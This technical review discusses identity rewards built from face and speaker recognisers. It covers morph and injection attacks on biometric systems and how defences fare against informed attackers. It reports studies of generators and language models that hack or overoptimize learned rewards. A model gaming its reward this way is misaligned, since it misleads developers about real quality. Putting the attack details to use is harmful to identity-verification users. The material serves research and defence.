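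If the two people have nothing in common (*c* = 0) and ρ is 0.52, the morph scores 0.37 against each, and a threshold of 0.4 rejects it. A better recogniser might raise ρ to 0.80, in which case the morph scores 0.57 and passes as both people. A higher ρ improves the matching of photographs of the same person, but it also raises the morph's score in proportion. The score also rises if the two people resemble each other. With *c* = 0.3, the morph scores 0.42 even on the weaker recogniser, which is enough to pass. This agrees with Ngan and Grother's observation that morphs work best with people of the same sex and similar age and race. A recogniser could avoid this problem by placing morphs away from both people, but training on ordinary photographs does nothing to encourage that.

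NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures vulnerability to morphs as the share of morphs that match both people, at a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. On a 2022 NIST chart, one recogniser matched both people in 24% of morphs and failed to match fewer than 1% of ordinary pairs. Another matched both people in 11% of morphs but failed to match 2.4% of ordinary pairs. Two examples can't establish a trade-off, but later results are consistent with one. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that leading developers had greatly reduced their failures on ordinary photographs over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs fell little if at all.

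### Two ways to detect a morph

Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, looking for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or irregularities around the iris and nostrils. Differential detectors also use a photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. In August 2025, NIST summarized the best results at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | Morphing software | Morphs detected |
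|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Familiar from training | up to 100% |
| Single-image | Unfamiliar | can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | Various | 72–90% |

A single-image detector that is near-perfect on morphs from one program can therefore miss most morphs from another, even if nobody optimized those morphs to evade it. Retouching a morph, or printing and scanning it, can also remove the traces that such a detector relies on.

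Ngan and Grother explain that differential detectors are more consistent because they usually build on face recognition technology and compare the identity in the two photographs. Like the check on generators that compares an output with a second photograph, they use information that isn't in the suspect picture. Ngan and Grother also suggest that investigators look for similarity scores that are lower than usual for one person but higher than usual for strangers. Ageing, injury and poor image quality can also produce such scores, so the scores justify investigation but don't prove that a photograph is a morph.

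Some researchers are trying to make single-image detectors less dependent on particular software. A team at the University of Ljubljana trains its detector, SelfMAD, on artificial traces like those that morphing leaves, without making actual morphs. The team found that this improved performance on other morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. The method widens the range of traces in the training data, but the developers still have to guess which traces future software will leave.

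Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Biometric Update reports that a leading differential detector would catch roughly 72% of morphs while flagging 1% of genuine photographs. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is a morph. Among 100,000, the detector would catch about 72 of the 100 morphs and flag 999 genuine photographs, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct. The true proportion of morphs is unknown. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which might also help estimate that proportion.

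### Video that bypasses the camera

In an injection attack, a digital image or video enters the system directly instead of passing through the camera. Ngan and colleagues describe it as a particular concern on personal devices, where software can imitate a camera and the receiving system may not easily detect this. NIST's 2023 test did not cover such attacks. A spoof detector that checks for the edge of a screen or the texture of paper won't find either in an injected video, because no print or screen was shown to the camera. The file also reaches the recogniser without the losses a camera would introduce.

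Testers have begun to use a European technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099:2024. In May 2026, the company Aware said that the laboratory BixeLab had found no successful injections in 900 test scenarios aligned with the specification, according to ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards*. This is Aware's statement about its own product, and the result covers only the methods that BixeLab tried.

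Operators can also control how pictures are taken and sent. For passport photographs, Ngan and Grother recommend attended photography or trusted equipment that sends the picture directly to the agency and uses cryptography to prevent tampering. These measures don't depend on recognising a fake by its appearance. Unattended equipment still needs spoof detection, because someone could show a secure camera a morph on a screen.

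### What known cases can show

Morphs have reached real identity documents. Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that activists from the group Peng had smuggled a photomontage into a passport. They also cite morphing cases that Matjaž Torkar, a Slovenian ministry official, presented at a 2022 conference on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* covered the session.

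These cases show that the attack is possible outside a laboratory, but they don't show how common it is. Ngan and Grother note that the cases detected so far came to light through traditional border security and immigration processes, and that nobody can easily measure how common morphs are without technical means of detecting them. The number of known cases depends on three quantities:

$$\text{known cases}=\text{attempts}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{discovery rate}$$

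The number of known spoofing cases isn't enough to tell a weak system with few attackers from a strong one with many. Ten known cases could mean ten attempts that all succeeded and were all discovered, or 10,000 attempts of which 10% succeeded and 1% of those successes were discovered.

Reporting is also selective. Activists want publicity, fraudsters avoid it, and a bank or border agency may prefer not to describe its failures. Attacks that a guard can see, such as the blended faces in the known morphs, are also more likely to become known than attacks that make invisible changes. The known morphs are therefore weak evidence about whether anybody has used adversarial features successfully against a working system.

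### Adding "is this real?" to a reward

To limit reward hacking, a developer could add a fake detector to an identity reward, so that the generator has to produce a face that both matches the person and looks real. No generated picture shows a person who was in front of a camera, so the detector can't use that as its test. It can only penalize signs of the fakes in its training data. This could remove known faults, such as certain blending errors or types of noise.

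Training would then push the generator toward pictures without those signs, including new kinds of fake on which nobody has tested the detector. Results for single-image morph detectors suggest that the detector could fail badly on such fakes, since a change of software alone defeated some of them. Training with the detector's gradients would steer the generator directly toward images the detector misses. Updating the detector as the generator changes, as Wu and colleagues did in face restoration, gives it examples of the new fakes, but only after the generator has begun to produce them.

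A detector that caught every fault would still accept a close copy of the reference photograph or a flawless portrait of someone else, because both look real.

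## Defences and what happens when they are tested

Spoof detectors don't change a recogniser's similarity score. Other defences try to make the score harder to manipulate, or try to flag manipulated pictures. A developer could build any of these defences into an identity reward, so it matters how well they work when somebody optimizes against them.

Many tests attack the recogniser as if the defence weren't there, so they don't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it and takes it into account. Training a generator has the same effect as such an attack, because it optimizes whatever score the developer computes and so takes into account any defence that affects that score.

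### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for worst-case small changes. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared 15 ordinary recognisers with nine defended ones by measuring the smallest change that would make each accept a picture as somebody else. Against an ordinary ArcFace network, the typical attack succeeded without changing any colour value by more than 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 255. Against an adversarially trained one, it needed changes of up to 11.4, about nine times as much. The attacks had full access to the trained network, which contains the whole defence, so the test represents an informed attacker.

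The gain came with a large loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained network was right on 87.7% of pairs in LFW, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary one and 97.3% for individual humans. Differences in training photographs probably don't explain the drop. Yang and colleagues used CASIA-WebFace for adversarial training, and *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) lists an ordinary ArcFace network trained on the same collection at 99.5%. That paper found only a slight loss of accuracy with its own form of adversarial training, but it used different attacks, so the two results don't show which recogniser was harder to fool.

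The protection is also narrower than the factor of nine suggests. During training, Yang and colleagues limited the largest change to any single colour value. When they measured the average change across the picture, the strongest attack needed 0.62 against the ordinary network and 2.35 against the defended one, about four times as much.

Work on general image classifiers suggests that robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models classified 50% to 84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary reference model. A substantial gap remained when the robust and ordinary models had the same architecture.

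Shapira and colleagues avoided this drawback by retraining ordinary recognisers on faces edited with StyleGAN, with some added noise. On LFW, one retrained recogniser matched 84.3% of pairs after moderately strong StyleGAN edits, up from 70.8%, and its accuracy on unedited pairs rose slightly, from 99.1% to 99.5%. The editing program had full access to the retrained recogniser. On the other photograph collection, the match rate rose less, from 59.6% to 65.4%, and under the strongest edits it barely rose (34.6% to 35.3%). The tests covered evasion, not impersonation.

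A higher match rate after this training isn't always an improvement. The training treated every edited face as still showing the same person. It allowed edits as large as those in the strongest test, although it searched for them for only three steps instead of 30. In that test, people judged only 33% of the edited pairs to show the same person. A recogniser trained this way may learn to ignore changes that people see as a loss of likeness. That could help a border agency looking for someone in disguise, but a generator rewarded by such a recogniser would gain less reward from getting those features right.

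### Cleaning the picture before recognition

Faint adversarial patterns are often fragile, so a system can try to destroy them before the picture reaches the recogniser. Simple methods compress the picture or reduce its range of colours. DiffPure, a more elaborate method, adds random noise to drown out the pattern and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

The simple methods that Yang and colleagues tested preserved accuracy, at 99.4% to 99.6%, but gave much less protection than adversarial training. The typical change needed for the same kind of impersonation attack to succeed was between 1.1 and 4.8 colour levels, compared with 10 to 13 for the adversarially trained networks.

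In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure, PIN and their own method, IWMF-Diff, on 500 manipulated pictures with InsightFace, a widely used recogniser. PIN cleans pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. IWMF-Diff first averages the colours in small, randomly chosen patches. The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that each system accepted when the attacker ignored the defence, used a general method against defences with random steps, or designed the attack for that particular defence.

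| Cleaning method | Genuine photographs rejected | Attacks accepted: defence ignored | Attacks accepted: general method | Attacks accepted: designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | – |
| PIN | 17.6% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 87.6% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 5.0% | 17.6% | 99.4% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.2% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 77.4% |

DiffPure did very well in the ordinary test and fairly well against the general method, but it stopped almost no attacks designed specifically for it. IWMF-Diff did better, though it still let in more than three quarters of the attacks. Without its random choices, 92% got through, so those choices account for some of its resistance.

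Even the good results in the ordinary test came partly from stricter thresholds. Wang, Sun and colleagues set each defended system's threshold so that the system rejected genuine photographs about as often as it accepted attacks. With the undefended system's threshold, the system defended by DiffPure accepted 69% of the attacks instead of 5%. It also accepted 95% of the attacks from one method that had no access to the recogniser, the same share as the undefended system.

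In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), a faster form of diffusion cleaning raised the share of attacks that ArcFace resisted from 0% to 86.8%. The results for DiffPure show that such a figure is evidence of protection against informed attackers only if the attacks were designed to counter the cleaning.

Cleaning is also poorly suited to realistic changes. Shapira and colleagues found that when the editing program did not account for the defence, DiffPure restored up to 36.6 percentage points of the matches lost to diffusion edits, which contain faint noise. DiffPure made matching worse by up to 6 points with StyleGAN edits. An identity reward that cleaned each picture before scoring it might remove some faint patterns, but it would not remove a pose copied from the reference photograph.

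### Detecting manipulated pictures

A detector is meant to flag manipulated pictures so that the system can reject or clean them. Developers usually train it as a classifier on ordinary and manipulated pictures. Some detectors examine the picture itself, and others look for unusual activity inside the recogniser.

According to Kilany and Mahfouz, the detectors commonly used to spot manipulated faces worked only in very restricted settings, where training and testing involved the same small group of people. They describe a newer system, FaceGuard, that trains on manipulated faces it generates itself. It cleans only the pictures it flags, so most genuine photographs reach the recogniser unchanged. In tests with six existing attack methods, they report high detection accuracy with no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. They also warn that such systems can become too specialised in the attacks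 they were trained on, and that many detection schemes can be bypassed. Good results against existing attacks don't show that a detector would withstand an attacker who has a copy of it.

A detector also doesn't identify the person in the picture. Shapira and colleagues point out that people edit photographs for harmless reasons, for example with beauty filters, so rejecting every edited picture would turn away many legitimate users. When a developer uses an identity reward, every picture it scores is synthetic. The developer needs to know whether a picture contains a pattern that distorts the score, which is harder to label than whether the picture has been edited.

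### Combining several recognisers

A system can average the scores of several recognisers or require all of them to accept a picture, so that a pattern exploiting a quirk of one network has less effect. Requiring all of them to accept can also mean rejecting more genuine users. If each of three recognisers wrongly rejects 2% of them, the combined system could reject up to 6%.

The evidence for this defence is mostly indirect. Yang and colleagues attacked each of their 15 recognisers and tried the resulting pictures on the others. Attacks transferred best between networks with similar architectures or similar losses. They transferred least from FaceNet, which differs from most of the others in both respects. Yang and colleagues suggest that using varied architectures and losses would limit transfer. A varied group might therefore resist an attack on one member, but an informed attacker would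 attack all the members together. Even a recogniser outside the attacked group can offer little protection. When Wang, Lu and colleagues used three recognisers to guide their diffusion edits, a fourth still accepted 86% of the pictures.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size can alter the recogniser's answer for a particular picture. It holds however much the attacker knows, so it doesn't depend on anyone having tried the right attack.

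One way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method, which works with networks of any size. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

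$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then *R* is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an ArcFace crop, that is less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to face recognisers and considered changes that should preserve a person's identity. The recognisers withstood the paper's attacks fairly well, but their certified accuracy was "remarkably low". The paper concludes that stronger attacks could fool them, which doesn't strictly follow, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). A low value can mean the recogniser is weak,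 or that the method can't prove its robustness.

The other main approach limits how fast a network's output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input does. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proved that this condition is enough to give certificates for face recognition, where the people to be recognised need not appear in the training data. Simple geometry shows why. Let **z** be a picture's embedding before the system scales it to length 1, θ its angle to the target's embedding, and τ the largest angle that the system accepts. A change δ moves **z** by at most ‖δ‖, so it can't produce a match if

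$$\|\delta\|<\|\mathbf z\|\sin(\theta-\tau)$$

(for a difference of at most 90°). For a stranger at 90° from the target and a threshold score of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.4 times the length of **z**. The guarantee therefore grows with the embedding's length, as Paik and colleagues also found. In their experiments, the usual training gave only a very small bound, so they proposed a different training method.

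A certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its radius. Kim, Paik and colleagues tested the certified recogniser on their generated faces and found it vulnerable. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the faces were new pictures rather than small changes to existing ones. A generator trained with an identity reward also makes new pictures. If training changes each colour value in an ArcFace crop by a tenth of its range, the total distance is about 19, roughly 60 times the radius in the smoothing example.

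### The record against informed attackers

DiffPure's collapse fits a long-standing pattern. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe early defences that hid a network's gradients. These confused attackers but didn't remove the weakness, and later work found ways around them. Attackers also defeated detectors, and then cleaning methods based on autoencoders. Wang, Sun and colleagues call resistance to informed attackers "the most challenging task, yet overlooked by many papers".

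Adversarial training has worked better than cleaning or detection, but it is only a partial defence. The recognisers that Shapira and colleagues retrained this way in 2026 still failed to match about half of the LFW pairs after the strongest edits made against them. The theory of non-robust features may explain the advantage. Adversarial training makes the recogniser rely less on faint patterns, whereas cleaning and detection leave that reliance in place and try to keep the patterns from reaching it.

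### How a generator in training differs from an attacker

A generator in training has the same access to the defence as an informed attacker. If the reward includes a cleaning step, the training program can usually compute gradients through it. If it can't, a method that uses only final scores can still improve the generator, as it can when scores are rounded. Random steps in the defence would probably slow training but not stop it, because their effects average out over many pictures.

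Unlike most attackers, a generator may also raise the score by improving likeness. Its prior, the ordinary training loss and any penalty for drift also restrict the pictures it can produce. Developers can look at the results and stop when the faces deteriorate, although adversarial features may not be visible.

Networks can learn to make adversarial changes as a general skill, not just for one picture at a time. This matters for generators, which have to learn something that works for many people and scenes. Kilany and Mahfouz describe AdvFaces, a network trained to alter faces so that recognisers no longer match them. Its training combined a recogniser's score with a term for realism and a limit on the size of the changes. Once trained, it needed only one photograph of a person, and 97.2% of its evasion attempts succeeded. Its changes often worked on other recognisers too.

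AdvFaces shows that a generator can learn adversarial changes despite a realism term when training requires the original face to stay almost the same. Identity rewards don't have that requirement, so a generator trained on them could raise its score by improving likeness instead. How often it does so depends on whether likeness or adversarial changes are easier to learn, which can't be determined from results for defended recognisers under attack.

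### Fixed and updated detectors

If the detector in a reward is fixed, nothing discourages the generator from repeating a fault that the detector misses. An updated detector can learn from the generator's latest pictures. In face restoration, Wu and colleagues found that an updated quality reward gave better aesthetic scores than a fixed one. Their reward model scored image quality, so applying the result to detectors of adversarial features is an inference.

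When Shapira and colleagues retrained a recogniser, it helped much more with edits made against the old version than with new edits made against the retrained one. By analogy, updating a detector should remove faults that the generator has already learned, but do less to prevent new ones. Each update would also change what the reward measures, so a developer would need a separate, fixed measure to tell whether the pictures were improving over time.

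### Using every recogniser or keeping one back

A developer with four recognisers could put all of them into the reward, or use three and keep one for checking. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that all the recognisers are equally sensitive, that the angle between any two of their gradients is ψ, and that each gradient consists of a part they all share and a part of its own. If a small change follows the average gradient of *k* recognisers, then

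$$\frac{\text{gain on a held-out recogniser}}{\text{average gain in the reward}}=\frac{\cos\psi}{\cos\psi+(1-\cos\psi)/k}$$

With ψ = 60°, the ratio is 0.50 for one recogniser, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. Adding the fourth recogniser to the reward therefore does little to reduce the influence of individual quirks, and it leaves no independent recogniser to check the result. Keeping it out of the reward seems better, though this conclusion comes from the calculation and not from training experiments.

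As *k* grows, the ratio in the formula approaches 1 whether the shared part consists of likeness, copying or shared adversarial features. A developer who trains with many recognisers should therefore expect good held-out scores even if likeness has not improved. If the developer repeatedly uses the held-out recogniser to choose the best version of the generator, that recogniser gradually becomes an optimization target too.

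### Robust and more accurate recognisers

A robust recogniser relies less on faint patterns, so it should give a generator more useful gradients, as in the example of Ann and Beth. But a recogniser only as accurate as the adversarially trained ArcFace network would often mistake one person for another, and a generator could score well with a face that only roughly resembles the right person.

The face-swapping experiments by Kim, Lee and Zhang come closest to such a comparison, because their smoother identity model produced better face shapes than ArcFace did. But they also designed the model to preserve more information about shape, and they didn't train it adversarially, so the result doesn't show how much robustness contributed. An adversarially trained recogniser might improve likeness in the same way, but this is an inference.

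There is more direct evidence for using a robust recogniser as a check. Kim, Paik and colleagues report that several adversarially trained recognisers withstood an attack using generated faces, whereas ordinary unseen recognisers accepted between 28% and 99.9% of such faces. The attack was not designed for the robust recognisers, and they might do worse against one that was, but a recogniser kept out of training wouldn't be subject to such an attack. Their resistance could also be partly due to a low acceptance rate for all faces. A developer would need to test them on real photographs of the same person to check that they don't reject good likenesses as well.

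## The same problem with voices and other learned rewards

Speaker recognisers compare recordings the way face recognisers compare photographs. Developers of voice-cloning systems use the similarity score as a reward, usually by comparing the generated speech with the prompt, a short recording of the person's voice given to the generator. *SwanVoice* (2026) and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), for example, describe a reward that combines speaker similarity with a measure of whether the generator pronounced the right words.

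### Gains on a second recogniser

In *F5R-TTS*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech generator with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that uses only final scores. The reward came from the recogniser WeSpeaker, and they checked the results with a different one, based on the speech model WavLM. After 1,100 updates, the WavLM score on 2,020 ordinary Chinese samples had risen from 0.689 to 0.730. They give no matching WeSpeaker scores and did no listening test, so the result doesn't show how much of the WeSpeaker gain transferred to WavLM or whether anyone could hear the improvement.

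Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, report scores from both the recogniser used in the reward and a held-out WavLM recogniser. They trained two public generators, CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS. The last column is the gain on the held-out recogniser divided by the gain on the one used in the reward.

| Speech | Rewarded recogniser | Held-out recogniser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, Chinese | 0.830 → 0.859 | 0.777 → 0.804 | 0.93 |
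| CosyVoice 3, English | 0.770 → 0.818 | 0.701 → 0.743 | 0.88 |
| F5-TTS, Chinese | 0.796 → 0.827 | 0.760 → 0.777 | 0.55 |
| F5-TTS, English | 0.753 → 0.790 | 0.677 → 0.705 | 0.76 |
| Real recordings, Chinese | 0.775 | 0.755 | – |
| Real recordings, English | 0.742 | 0.734 | – |

On difficult Chinese sentences, such as tongue twisters, the ratio for F5-TTS fell to 0.34. These ratios are rough because two recognisers can score the same improvement differently. Still, most of the gain usually carried over, as it did for faces in IPRO.

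Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude that training did not hack the reward model. Their check with a held-out recogniser makes it unlikely that most of the gain comes from a quirk of one recogniser, but it doesn't rule out copying of the prompt recording, because both recognisers compare the speech with the same prompt. After training, CosyVoice 3's English speech scored higher against the prompt than real recordings of the same speakers did, even on the held-out recogniser (0.743 against 0.734). Since a clone can't sound more like a person than the person does, the higher score may come from matching features of that one recording, such as the speaker's mood, the microphone and the room.

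WavLM recognisers are also becoming less useful as an independent check. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system trained with a similarity reward from a WavLM recogniser, so a WavLM score for that system would measure success at the training objective.

### What listeners heard

Wang, Tian and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language to compare 30 samples from before and after training. The listeners preferred the trained versions overall and for similarity of timbre, so they could hear at least some of the gain.

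An older experiment separates the effects of the speaker score and other rewards. In *DMOSpeech*, Li, Kumar and Jin (2024) made a faster version of a speech generator and trained it with a speaker-similarity loss, a loss for getting the words right, or both. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how similar the voice was to the prompt and how natural it sounded.

| Speech | Similarity score | Rated similarity | Rated naturalness | Word errors |
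|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow generator | 0.55 | 4.03 | 4.22 | 9.5% |
| Fast generator, neither loss | 0.53 | 3.69 | 4.19 | 5.7% |
| With word loss | 0.55 | 3.73 | 4.25 | 1.8% |
| With speaker loss | 0.70 | 4.35 | 4.07 | 6.6% |
| With both losses | 0.69 | 4.35 | 4.27 | 1.9% |
| Real recordings | 0.67 | 3.51 | 4.37 | 2.2% |

The speaker loss raised the rated similarity by 0.66 points, which is good evidence that an identity reward can produce an audible improvement. On its own, the speaker loss also made the speech less natural and less intelligible, but adding the word loss removed both problems without reducing the rated similarity.

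Two other results in the table call for caution. The slow generator and the fast one with the word loss have the same similarity score, yet listeners rated the slow one 0.3 points higher for similarity. Li, Kumar and Jin suggest that the fast generator drifted toward a more generic voice while keeping the broad features that the recogniser measures. Listeners also rated real recordings of the person as less similar to the prompt than almost all of the clones. They had only the prompt for comparison, so they may have rewarded closeness to that recording, like judges who see a single reference photograph.

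Other evidence suggests that a given score means less for a synthetic voice than for a real one. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The recordings were of 100 American public figures, and some pairs included a clone or a morph, which is a mixture of two people's voices. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for two different real recordings of one speaker, compared with 59% when one recording was a clone of that speaker.

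Tang and Groh then fitted a straight line between each model's similarity score and the share of "same" answers:

$$\hat P(\text{same})=\beta_0+\beta_1 c$$

Here *c* is the score. The slope β₁ was steeper for real pairs than for synthetic ones in all eleven speech models Tang and Groh tested. For the six models trained to recognise speakers, it was 13% to 64% steeper. At high scores, listeners therefore accepted synthetic pairs less often than the results for real pairs would predict. Tang and Groh did not optimize the voices against these models, so the gap can appear without any search for a high score. However, the synthetic voices came from one commercial system, and about nine in ten of the synthetic pairs contained morphs, so the size of the gap may differ for ordinary clones from other systems.

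More accurate speaker recognisers did not reliably agree better with listeners, and the PerFace study found the same for face verification. A recogniser called resemblyzer had an error rate of 12% at identifying speakers in this test, but its scores tracked listeners' answers as well as the scores of recognisers with error rates below 2% did. Its scores agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than 72% of individual listeners achieved.

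Speaker embeddings leave out some features of a voice, which may explain part of the mismatch. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. Rewarding a generator with such an embedding does little to make it reproduce how a person speeds up or pauses, much as rewarding one with a face recogniser may leave the wrong jawline in place. The mismatch can also cause a system to score lower than listeners' ratings would suggest. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that listeners rated its speaker similarity highly, but that its similarity scores were lower than those of other leading systems. It attributes the lower scores partly to biases in the recogniser and partly to how its generator uses the prompt.

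### Gains that were hard to hear

The clearest case of a score rising without an audible gain in likeness comes from a different task, extracting one person's speech from a recording of several people. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) trained one system with a speaker-similarity loss and a speech-quality loss, and another without either. The system trained with these losses reached a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the other, with the same rate of transcription errors. The researchers listened to a few examples and heard no significant difference in the speaker's identity. Stronger optimization for similarity even made the system produce sounds resembling the target speaker when the recording contained only noise.

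Extraction probably leaves less room for real improvement than cloning, because the person's own voice is already in the recording. A system that separates it well has little likeness left to gain. In the selection formula, this means the results vary little in likeness, so errors account for more of the differences in score.

Klement and colleagues listened informally, but they also measured how far they could move the score by optimizing finished recordings directly. Barely perceptible changes raised the average similarity from 0.52 to 0.82 when they targeted a recogniser for English speech, and to 0.99 when they also targeted one for Chinese. The rate of transcription errors did not change, so a check for intelligibility would have missed these changes. A held-out recogniser would probably have exposed them, since similarity on the Chinese recogniser stayed at about 0.5 when only the English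 one was targeted.

Researchers have also searched for master voices, the spoken equivalent of master faces. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (Kim, 2026) describes work by Marras and colleagues that optimized a voice cloner's output to match many speakers at once. As with a master face, most of such a voice's matches can't be due to likeness.

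### Quality scores for speech

Speech developers also use learned predictors of sound quality to reward generators. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) tests what happens when an enhancer, a program that cleans up noisy speech, trains on one of these predictors. The study checks the result against several other measures, including PESQ, a standard formula that compares the output with the clean original, and a measure of fidelity to that original in decibels.

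| Change after training | Original predictor | Repaired predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the predictor in the reward | +0.263 | +0.269 |
| PESQ | −0.226 | −0.034 |
| Fidelity to the original | −6.1 dB | −5.8 dB |
| NISQA, another learned predictor | +0.335 | +0.300 |
| UTMOS, another learned predictor | +0.018 | +0.057 |

With the original predictor, the reward rose while PESQ and fidelity fell. NISQA and UTMOS rose too, so a developer who used either as a held-out check would have seen an improvement. A third learned predictor, DNSMOS, fell slightly.

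The repaired predictor had learned to give manipulated audio lower scores. Training on it largely avoided the fall in PESQ, but fidelity still dropped by almost as much as before. The repaired predictor gave the enhancer a score of 3.72 before either round of training, 2.77 after it had exploited the original predictor, and 3.99 after training on the repaired predictor itself. As with the retrained face recognisers, the update helped more against an old exploit than against optimization of the updated model.

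Some reward hacking in speech is much easier to notice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a generator that learned to end its recordings abruptly. *RRPO* (2025), which trains generators to speak with emotion, uses ratings from 20 native speakers as its main evidence of whether a generator has hacked its reward.

### Curves that rise and then fall

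The best-known measurements of this problem come from language models. Gao and colleagues needed many judgements of helpfulness, which are expensive to collect from people, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled which of two answers was better, and they trained "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

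They plotted quality against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. It measures how far optimization has moved the model. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed one formula when they picked the best of *n* answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

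The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, including its size. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and quality returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The second curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

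Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. Quality then peaks at *d* = 2.5. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Quality would return to its starting value only with about 200 billion answers. Selection therefore reaches the harmful part of the curve slowly. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because it changes the model's weights instead of relying on sampling a rare answer.

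*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results as well. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than that it rises and then falls.

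*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Researchers also did not fit such a curve for an identity reward in any of the face or voice experiments described here, so a developer can't use these formulas to calculate when to stop training.

### Rewards for pictures

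Image generators trained on general rewards show the same pattern, with faults that depend on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro on several rewards. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences between pictures, led to oversaturated colours. An object detector that checks whether the requested things are present led to simple scenes built around a few objects. Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself and made others worse.

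Some faults appeared with every reward. The pictures contained distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, where one picture in each pair had such faults and the other did not. HPS scored the faultless picture higher in 53% of pairs, about the rate expected from guessing, and the best existing reward did so in 68%. They then used about 200 example images to build a reward for detecting these faults, and it reached 80%.

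A drift penalty is the usual protection, but it also slows useful learning, as it did in IPRO. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture *x*, they calculate

$$U(x)=w\bigl(R(x)\bigr)-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\bigl(R_n(x)\bigr)$$

where *w* is the share of the other pictures in the batch that *x* beats, *R* is the reward in training, and *R*ₙ are *K* other rewards used only for comparison. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but 30% and 40% on two others, *U* is 0.60. The method penalizes drift for only about the 10% of pictures with the highest values. It also regularly replaces the original model in the penalty with a more recent version, and gives extra reward to good pictures that differ from the rest.

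He and colleagues trained one generator to write legible text in its pictures, and separately to arrange objects as described. The table shows the training reward and the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training.

| Training | Text reward | HPSv3 | Arrangement reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No drift penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
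| Penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

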